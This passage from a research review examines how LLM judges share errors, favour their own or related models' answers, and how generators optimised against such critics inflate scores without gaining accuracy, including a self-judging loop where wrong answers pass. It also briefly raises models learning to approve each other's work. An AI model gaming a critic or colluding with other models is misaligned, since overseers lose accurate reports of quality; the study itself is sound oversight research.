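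Two language models are a doubtful pair of anchors. If both share the judges' common-mode error, subtracting their scores cancels it, and the estimate omits the error it was meant to measure. An exact check, such as an answer key, combined with a separate judge is more credible. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

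The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers used 80 pairs of responses to try to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guarantee for the maths problems, but the guarantee was no tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. They estimated that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli had stronger reference labels than most studies. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, plus 1,000 from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses.

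Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges and applied the formula for effective votes. A simulation then estimated how accurate the majority vote would be if the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
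|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The table's comparison unfairly favors the best single judge, because identifying that judge requires the correct labels. Even so, the panel's accuracy was far below what independent judges would have reached. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges voted unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

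More judges would not have helped much, because panels of five already averaged 1.96 effective votes on MNLI, and a correlation of 0.391 limits any panel to about 2.6. Accuracy-weighted voting and a standard statistical method for combining unreliable raters closed at most 11% of the gap to the performance predicted for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and slightly lowered the effective votes, to 1.94.

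### What sharing a model or a family adds

Developers usually try to diversify a panel by choosing models from different companies. The clearest evidence on judges that share all their weights comes from *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), which used 21 judges to check whether product descriptions supported claims about attributes such as colour. Each "family" in the paper is one model with three different prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 within families and at 0.34 across them, so the 0.53 measures the effect of sharing all the weights, not the effect of using different but related models.

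By the formula, three judges with a correlation of 0.53 count as 1.46 effective votes, and three with a correlation of 0.34 count as 1.79. Using different models was also more accurate than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. All 21 judges together counted as about 2.6 effective votes.

This panel, unlike Kohli's, clearly beat its best member, with 95.2% accuracy against 92.1%. Part of that lead may come from how the researchers set the reference labels. They accepted 88.9% of the labels without expert review because the panel's majority agreed with the data generator's label. An expert checked 400 of these and found that 3% were wrong.

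Relatedness has a smaller effect among separate models from one company. In Kohli's MNLI results, the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.437 and the two Meta models at 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for models from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs each consisted of models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.603. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each company reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. On RewardBench, the gap between same-company and cross-company pairs was wider, at 0.109.

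Gorbett and colleagues compared many more pairs, using 15 open models from five families. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them with one type of probe, and at 0.42 and 0.35 with another. When they compared only models of similar size, the difference between within-family and cross-family correlations was no longer statistically significant.

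Lower correlation does not reduce shared mistakes by as much as one might expect. If two critics have false-acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the share of wrong answers that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two critics that each pass 20% of wrong answers will both pass 9.8% of them if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each critic passes only 15% of wrong answers, both will pass 6.8%. Improving the critics can therefore reduce shared errors more than replacing one with a model from another family. In the measurements by Gorbett and colleagues, cross-family pairing reduced the share of wrong answers that both critics passed from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe, and increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

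Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied more directly how much reward models share. They trained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds, which also changed the text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But two reward models from different base copies picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time.

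In one experiment, ensembles of five reward models chose among summaries, and a larger reward model compared each choice with a summary from the original generator. An ensemble whose members differed from pretraining onward won 90% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single reward model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and might share some of their errors, but a separately trained judge, PaLM 2, also favoured the ensembles over single models.

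Even the more diverse ensembles kept some shared faults, which reinforcement learning could exploit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. If an ensemble's members share a bias, adding more members brings the trained generator closer to what their biased average rewards, not to true quality.

Choosing models by measured differences may work better than choosing them by company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for a high diversity score with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, they gave 7.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.3 for the other groups. On the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 42.7 wrong answers per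 100, compared with 47.0, but they also gave slightly fewer correct answers and left more questions unanswered. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, so the benefit for critics has yet to be shown.

### Hard questions and shared mistakes

Errors can correlate because some questions are hard. Kohli allowed for this by sorting items into difficulty levels by how much the 100 annotators disagreed, then estimating each judge's errors separately at each level. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction with three levels, and 13.5% with ten. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. A wrong label also correlates errors, because it makes every judge that answered correctly look wrong at once, but the result on these clear items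 makes it unlikely that wrong labels account for most of the correlation.

Questions that people find hard are not necessarily the ones that models find hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) estimates difficulty from the models' own results, using 72 language models and questions from 57 subjects. Once the statistical model let questions differ in difficulty, the excess correlation between language models shrank. This method may overcorrect, because if most models have learned the same falsehood, the question will look hard and the analysis will count their shared mistake as difficulty. The remaining excess correlation therefore depends on how researchers define a hard question.

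Numerical estimates also help separate shared error from question difficulty, because their errors have a direction. If a question is only hard, every model's estimate might be inaccurate, but some should be too high and others too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. Across its four sets of results, the correlation between models' errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.83, and from 0.40 to 0.69 after the analysis removed a general trend related to the size of the answer. The models therefore tended to miss in the same direction. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

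Averaging cannot remove the correlation, whether it comes from difficulty or from a shared falsehood, but the distinction matters more for best-of-K selection. Kohli's correlation compares errors across different items, so it mixes errors that affect all responses to a prompt equally with errors that favour one response over another. Only the second kind can change which response wins. The figure of 1.59 in the table of bounds therefore illustrates the size of the effect and does not predict a real panel's performance.

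### Open answers and close votes

Kohli's tasks all had a short list of possible verdicts, but many critics score open-ended answers. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that correlations among 13 judges' ratings of such answers averaged 0.49 on two datasets with human reference ratings and 0.71 on one with GPT-4 reference ratings. By the 1/ρ rule, these values would limit a panel to about 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes. These limits are probably too low, because the correlations are between scores, not errors, and good judges should give similar scores when some answers are better than others.

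*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 cases in which a decision model, a different kind of judge from a prompted language model, was confidently wrong when grading against written criteria. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Errors in the reference grades could explain some of these matches.

The number of effective votes can also understate the value of a new source of evidence. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) replaced one judge's vote with the result of a test suite on panels that judged computer code. The number of effective votes barely changed, with an estimated difference of −0.04 and a confidence interval that included zero. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the majority is ahead by a single vote. On those decisions, accuracy rose by 10.4 to 23.3 percentage points in the three main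 configurations.

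## Tests in which judges score fixed answers

A judge may score its own answers, or a related model's, more leniently than an unrelated model's. The most direct test has the judge score a fixed set of answers, then compares its scores with another measure of quality. No generator learns from the scores, so any favouritism was already in the judge.

The main difficulty is that the favoured answers may be better. A model that picks its own answer in 80% of comparisons might be biased, or it might have written the better answer 80% of the time.

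### Self-preference

The best-known early demonstration of self-preference is *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Language models compared summaries of news articles, including summaries they had written. They could often recognise their own summaries and tended to prefer them, and the models that were better at recognising their own summaries preferred them more strongly. The design did not fully separate this preference from real differences in quality.

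In an online discussion of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a commenter suggested that a judge could favor its own answers without recognizing them. To grade an answer, a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the results. Two runs of one model are more likely to agree than runs of two different models, so the judge would mark its own answers as correct more often, including when both runs make the same error.

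Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored each answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. The bias is

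P(picks its own answer both times) − P(picks a designated outside answer both times)

where the second term comes from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own.

| Judge | Picks own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
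| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. A judge with little bias can still be unreliable. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias near zero, but it almost never chose the same answer when the two answers swapped places, and when one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer only 51% of the time. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the clearly better answer 87% of the time but still favoured its own answers.

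The baseline corrects for how consistently a judge chooses, but not for which style it prefers. Yang and colleagues' baseline counts each outside pair twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so it equals half the rate of consistent choices whatever the judge's preferred style. A judge that both writes and favours long answers would therefore appear to favour itself. The definition of equal quality also depends on the two scoring models. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers that were hard to separate using those models, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs.

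Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. They took 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked a medical search service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which appeared in random order without names. The main measure is

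answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. It was positive for all eight judges, ranging from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a second test, the models ranked transcripts of 200 simulated consultations with patients, and the average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62, depending on the length of the transcript.

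Other measures from the same verdicts give different impressions. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also usually ranked that answer first. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a strict judge marks competing answers down even further. The difference matters because a system that accepts every answer above a fixed score depends on the judge's scores, while one that picks the best of several answers depends on its rankings.

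Detailed grading criteria do not seem to remove the bias. The judges in the main medical test scored five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before ranking the answers. When they ranked answers to 100 of the questions without criteria, the average bias was +1.26, almost the same as with them. Ansari and colleagues also cite Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), who found that self-preference persists even when judges grade against objective yes-or-no criteria.

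The structure of the grading task may matter more. Yang and colleagues had each of four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of that judge's five choices. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help and sometimes raised the bias slightly.

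The physicians' blind review is incomplete, so the medical results can't yet be checked against human judgment. Each judge's bias is measured against the other seven judges, so a model with unusual but correct medical views would also show a positive bias.

### Why hard questions can look like self-preference

Several earlier studies used answer keys or other labels to find questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's. They then measured how often the judge still voted for its own answer. This method excludes votes that the judge's answer deserved, but it also selects questions that the judge answered badly. A model that can't solve a problem will often struggle to tell a right solution from a wrong one. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself.

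Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. Let s(A, B) be the probability that the judge votes for answer A over answer B. For each question on which the judge's answer o_J was worse than a reference answer o_R, they found a third model's answer o_K that was also worse than o_R. Their measure is

Δ = s(o_J, o_R) − s(o_K, o_R)

The judge sees the same question and the same better answer both times, and only the worse answer changes. For a judge that guesses, Δ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the judge votes for its own worse answer with probability 0.60 and for the third model's with probability 0.45, Δ is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and only this difference counts as self-preference. The second term is called the evaluator-quality baseline because it measures how easily any bad answer to that question misleads the judge.

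The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The table gives some of the results, all for questions where the judge's own answer was worse.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over the baseline (Δ, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
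| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500, mathematics problems | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | XSum, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues report an average reduction of 89.6%. This matches the plain average, over 50 combinations of judge and task, of the percentage by which Δ falls below the original vote. The 50 exclude the four combinations that used news summaries. The reduction exceeds 100% wherever a judge voted more often for the other model's worse answer than for its own, and those cases raise the average. Across the same 50 combinations, judges gave their own worse answers 38.8% of the vote on average, 4.8 percentage points more than they gave other models' worse answers.

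The excess was positive and statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, and it tended to be larger in bigger models. Qwen2.5-72B showed it on mathematics, knowledge questions and code, although the mathematics result is based on only 20 examples. On translation and truthfulness, it was significant for every judge tested. On news summaries, the task used in the 2024 demonstration, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both voted less often for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. GPT-5 labelled which summaries were worse, and some of those labels could be wrong.

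A positive excess could mean that the judge prefers its own style of writing, or just that it agrees with an answer it also believes. To separate these explanations, the researchers repeated the test using only third-model answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, knowledge questions and code, Qwen2.5-32B's excess stayed at about 12 points, Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Agreement with the final answer therefore does not explain all of the preference in these large models.

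Asking the judge to reason before voting gave mixed results here too. On mathematics, the excess for Qwen2.5-14B was −2.8 points without reasoning and +18.4 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the excess was negative in both cases.

The 89.6% overstates how much of the problem the control removes for someone who needs a critic to catch errors. When their own answers were worse, the judges still gave them more than a third of the vote. Under the control, most of those votes appear to come from poor judgment on hard questions, which would also make the judges miss other models' errors. If so, a more capable judge might help more than an unrelated one of similar ability, as with the panels described earlier.

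The same reasoning applies to the medical study. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7, so random ranking would have given that model a bias of about +2.5 without any favouritism. A little noise could therefore explain its actual bias of +0.32. The other judges placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at about 4.7, so random ranking would have given it a bias of only about +0.2. Noise can't explain its actual bias of +2.94.

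### The effect of author labels

In most of these tests the judge does not see who wrote an answer, but it might be able to tell from the style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style by having models select story elements instead of writing. Each of ten models chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200, and did so 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

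Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Much of this difference reflected quality, because other judges also scored some of those selections highly. Adjusting for quality and for each judge's strictness left an average advantage of 0.18 points, which fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly every selection similar scores.

They then told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, whoever had made it. The true author made no significant difference to the score. Six of the ten judges raised their earlier scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest.

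Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Software that tells a model to review its own draft applies the same kind of label.

Revealing the models' names had a different effect in the medical study, where the average rank bias on 200 questions fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15, when each answer carried its model's name. The two studies' results may be compatible, because a judge told that an answer is its own doesn't have to work out whether a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to itself, but neither study tested that explanation. Real names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025), who put model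 names on blog posts. The name Claude raised the scores given by all three judges, and the name Gemini lowered scores.

### Judges and models that make similar mistakes

A judge that never grades its own work might still favour models that resemble it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures resemblance with a statistic called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions with how often they would do so if they were equally accurate but unrelated:

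κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means complete agreement.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and every question has four options. Unrelated models would both be right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. They would both be wrong 16% of the time, and in a third of those cases they would choose the same wrong option, which adds 5.3%. The expected agreement is therefore 41.3%.

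Now suppose that both models are right on 45 questions and both are wrong on 25. If they choose the same wrong option on 20 of those 25, they agree on 65 questions, and κ is (0.65 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.40. If they choose the same wrong option on only 5, κ is about 0.15. An older measure called error consistency records only whether each model was right or wrong, so it gives 0.375 in both cases. CAPA can also use the probabilities that the models assign to each option instead of only their first choices.

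The researchers used 8,707 difficult questions that made sense with or without answer options. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice version. Without the options, 39 models wrote their own answers, and nine judges marked each one right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

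Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the share of its answers the judge accepted averaged 0.84. Accuracy accounts for part of this, because similarity, as measured by CAPA, still tends to be lower between a strong judge and a weak model. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, all statistically significant. Squared, these correlations mean that similarity explains 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The effect was smallest for Llama-3.3-70B and generally weaker for the largest judges.

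Shared false beliefs would be enough to cause this affinity bias, even if the judge did not favour the model's style. CAPA measures that kind of overlap. However, the accuracy figures come from the multiple-choice version, while the judges marked free-text answers. Some models may be better at writing answers than their multiple-choice results suggest, and the accuracy control would not fully account for this.

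### Preference leakage through training data

A judge can also favour a generator trained on text written by the judge or a related model. To measure this preference leakage, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

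The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

The main comparison of relationships used students that had learned from GPT-4o and from Gemini, both starting from the base model Mistral-7B.

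| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the writer had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance: the writer had trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.8% |

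In the inheritance tests, the judge's tendencies passed to a Mistral model and then, through that model's answers, to a new student. The extra step barely reduced the bias. The bias was much smaller when the judge and writer were related only by belonging to the same family. The judges from different series were also older and weaker, so noisier verdicts may explain part of the low score in the last row.

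The students' style seems to account for much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, and their accuracy on a yes-or-no task was between 30% and 53%. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues also used another model to rewrite the answers while keeping their content. Leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewrite removed stylistic habits, to 9.8% when it removed formatting habits, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording.

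The score was near zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, at −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with another. This does not show that those judges were fair, because the score measures only the difference between two judges. If both favored the same features in the students' answers and overrated those answers equally, the score would still be zero.

### How much a shared family matters

Other experiments have found different degrees of family favouritism. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that process text and images write and score captions for 4,500 pictures. After adjusting for each judge's general scoring habits and each model's average quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions and some also favoured those of other models in their family. The researchers suggest reused components and overlapping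 training data as causes but did not test them separately.

In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it does not by itself separate self-preference from family preference. Combining it with the earlier average allows a rough estimate, if both averages weight the models equally. Let *a* be the advantage that an answer gets from its own model and *b* the advantage it gets from the other model in the family, both compared with outside judges. Then

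(a + b) / 2 = 1.27  
a − b / 7 = 1.22

The second equation contains b / 7 because one of the seven other judges belongs to the same family. Solving the equations gives about 1.39 places for *a* and 1.16 for *b*. Most of the apparent self-preference would then extend to the other model from the same developer. Relative to self-preference, this family effect is much larger than the one Li and colleagues measured, but their judges were scoring student models that had only learned from the answers of a model related to the judge.

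Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found a weaker effect. Models trained to have different characters, meaning different dispositions and values, scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from models that shared their character or family.

Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data does. A judge from the same family as the generator might therefore notice things about it that an outsider would miss. In Garg's experiment, however, sharing a family did not help a judge recognise the character of a story's author.

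The tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since judging a story differs from ranking medical answers. Model families also differ in more than ancestry, so a study's result for "family" depends heavily on which families it includes. In the medical study, the average bias of the two OpenAI judges was more than twice that of any other pair.

### Limits of testing fixed answers

A test on fixed answers can miss a rare error. If a judge overrates a phrase that a generator uses once in every 1,000 answers, a test with 620 answers from that generator has a 54% chance (0.999⁶²⁰) of not including the phrase. Even if the phrase appears once, it will hardly change the average bias, although training could later make the phrase common.

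These tests also provide little evidence about deliberate coordination, because the judge usually sees each answer once, without the author's name or any record of earlier exchanges. Two models that had learned to approve each other's work might not be able to identify each other's answers. Naming the author would restore some of the missing information, but the label or the model's reputation could then affect the score.

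## What happens when a generator is trained against a critic

When a critic's score decides what a generator produces, an error that a test on fixed answers would almost never reveal can become common. If a critic overrates a phrase found in one answer in 1,000, by enough to outweigh every other difference in the scores, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts yields the phrase 1.6% of the time, and choosing from 256 drafts yields it 23% of the time.

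Training goes further because it changes the generator itself. Each round of reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely, so the next batch contains more examples of the overrated phrase to reinforce. If each round doubled the odds of the phrase, it would appear in under 1% of answers after three rounds, half after ten and 97% after fifteen. Someone who read 20 answers after the third round would probably not see it.

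### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers had often seen this effect before Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked the generator's gold score.

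They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a statistic for how far the generator's probabilities have moved from their starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score R starts at zero, the results fitted these curves:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero puts its peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n selection and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, the whole gain has disappeared at twice the peak distance.

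For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 drafts and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further for the same gain, so KL divergences from the two methods are not comparable.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the generator close to its starting point, and this had much the same effect as stopping training early. Generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL distance from their starting points.

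Simple noise in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall. If the error is independent of quality and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gain in quality of

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the variances were equal, half of every apparent gain would be real, and quality would never decline. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as a feature that correlates with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

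Some training methods use no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains a generator directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also described the results of such methods well, with GPT-4's comparisons as the gold measure.

All the models in the 2022 experiments came from the GPT-3 series, so the curves show how a related critic fails under optimisation but do not compare it with an unrelated one.

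### A model that learns from its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the closest relationship between generator and critic, in which one model writes the answers and grades them. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and the school maths problems in GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged each answer without an answer key. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used DPO to make the accepted ones more likely. Each run repeated this loop once, with new questions.

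To find out what the model had learned, Zhou ran what the paper calls a hidden-anchor audit. The anchor compares the model's final answer to each of 1,319 separate test questions with a known solution. Its results never enter a prompt or a reward, so the model can't be trained to exploit it. If the judge's pass rate rises much more than accuracy does, the judge must be passing more wrong answers.

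Across three runs, the pass rate rose from 0.72 to an average of 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after. It accepted about 96% of right answers both times, so by the end it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The judge overstated accuracy by 51 percentage points before training, and two rounds of training added about 23 more.

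Because the generator and judge shared weights, training might have made the judge more lenient without changing the answers much. Zhou checked this by freezing the original judge and giving it answers from before and after training. On 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the untrained generator and 89% of those from the trained one, so the answers themselves had changed. After training, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

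A further control used the same training method and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The judge's pass rate barely moved, and accuracy rose by three points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO alone.

Results varied when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points without a matching rise in accuracy in three of five runs, and did not rise in the other two. The three runs where it rose produced longer answers, unlike the Qwen runs, so answer length is not a reliable warning sign.

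Self-judging can also work. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B learned to solve integrals by training on its own verdicts, and it kept improving on test problems. Its false-acceptance rate was about 10%, though this rose slowly during training. In Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-4B's rate began at 65%, so training could reward many more wrong answers.

### Which tasks are exposed

A short calculation limits how far a judge can overstate accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the false-acceptance rate and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge's pass rate is

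p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy is

p − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If a generator is right 90% of the time, the gap is at most 10 points, however bad the judge is. Zhou computed this limit from accuracy before training and compared it with the gap afterwards.

| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
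|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, a GSM8K variant, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The bound is an arithmetic limit that could fail here only if training lowered accuracy, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The measurements are informative because they show how close the gap came to the limit, and it came very close when accuracy was low.

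Zhou deliberately lowered the accuracy by making the generator reply in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which left more errors to exploit without changing the task. A developer would not normally run Qwen3-4B on school maths this way, so the 0.20 accuracy stands in for a task at the edge of a model's ability. A test on programming problems was more natural. Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning allowed, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them. Choosing programs by its verdicts widened the gap from 0.20 with a single draft to 0.59 with 16 drafts, while the share that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

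To rank settings by risk before training, Zhou multiplies the fraction of wrong answers the model initially accepts by the fraction of its answers that are wrong. For Qwen3-4B on the main task, this gives 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and training it on its own verdicts had a smaller effect, consistent with its lower score.

### How other judges rate the same errors

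A judge from another family might catch errors that the self-judge missed. Zhou gave answers from before and after training to several judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers these judges accepted in the run where the errors transferred least.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
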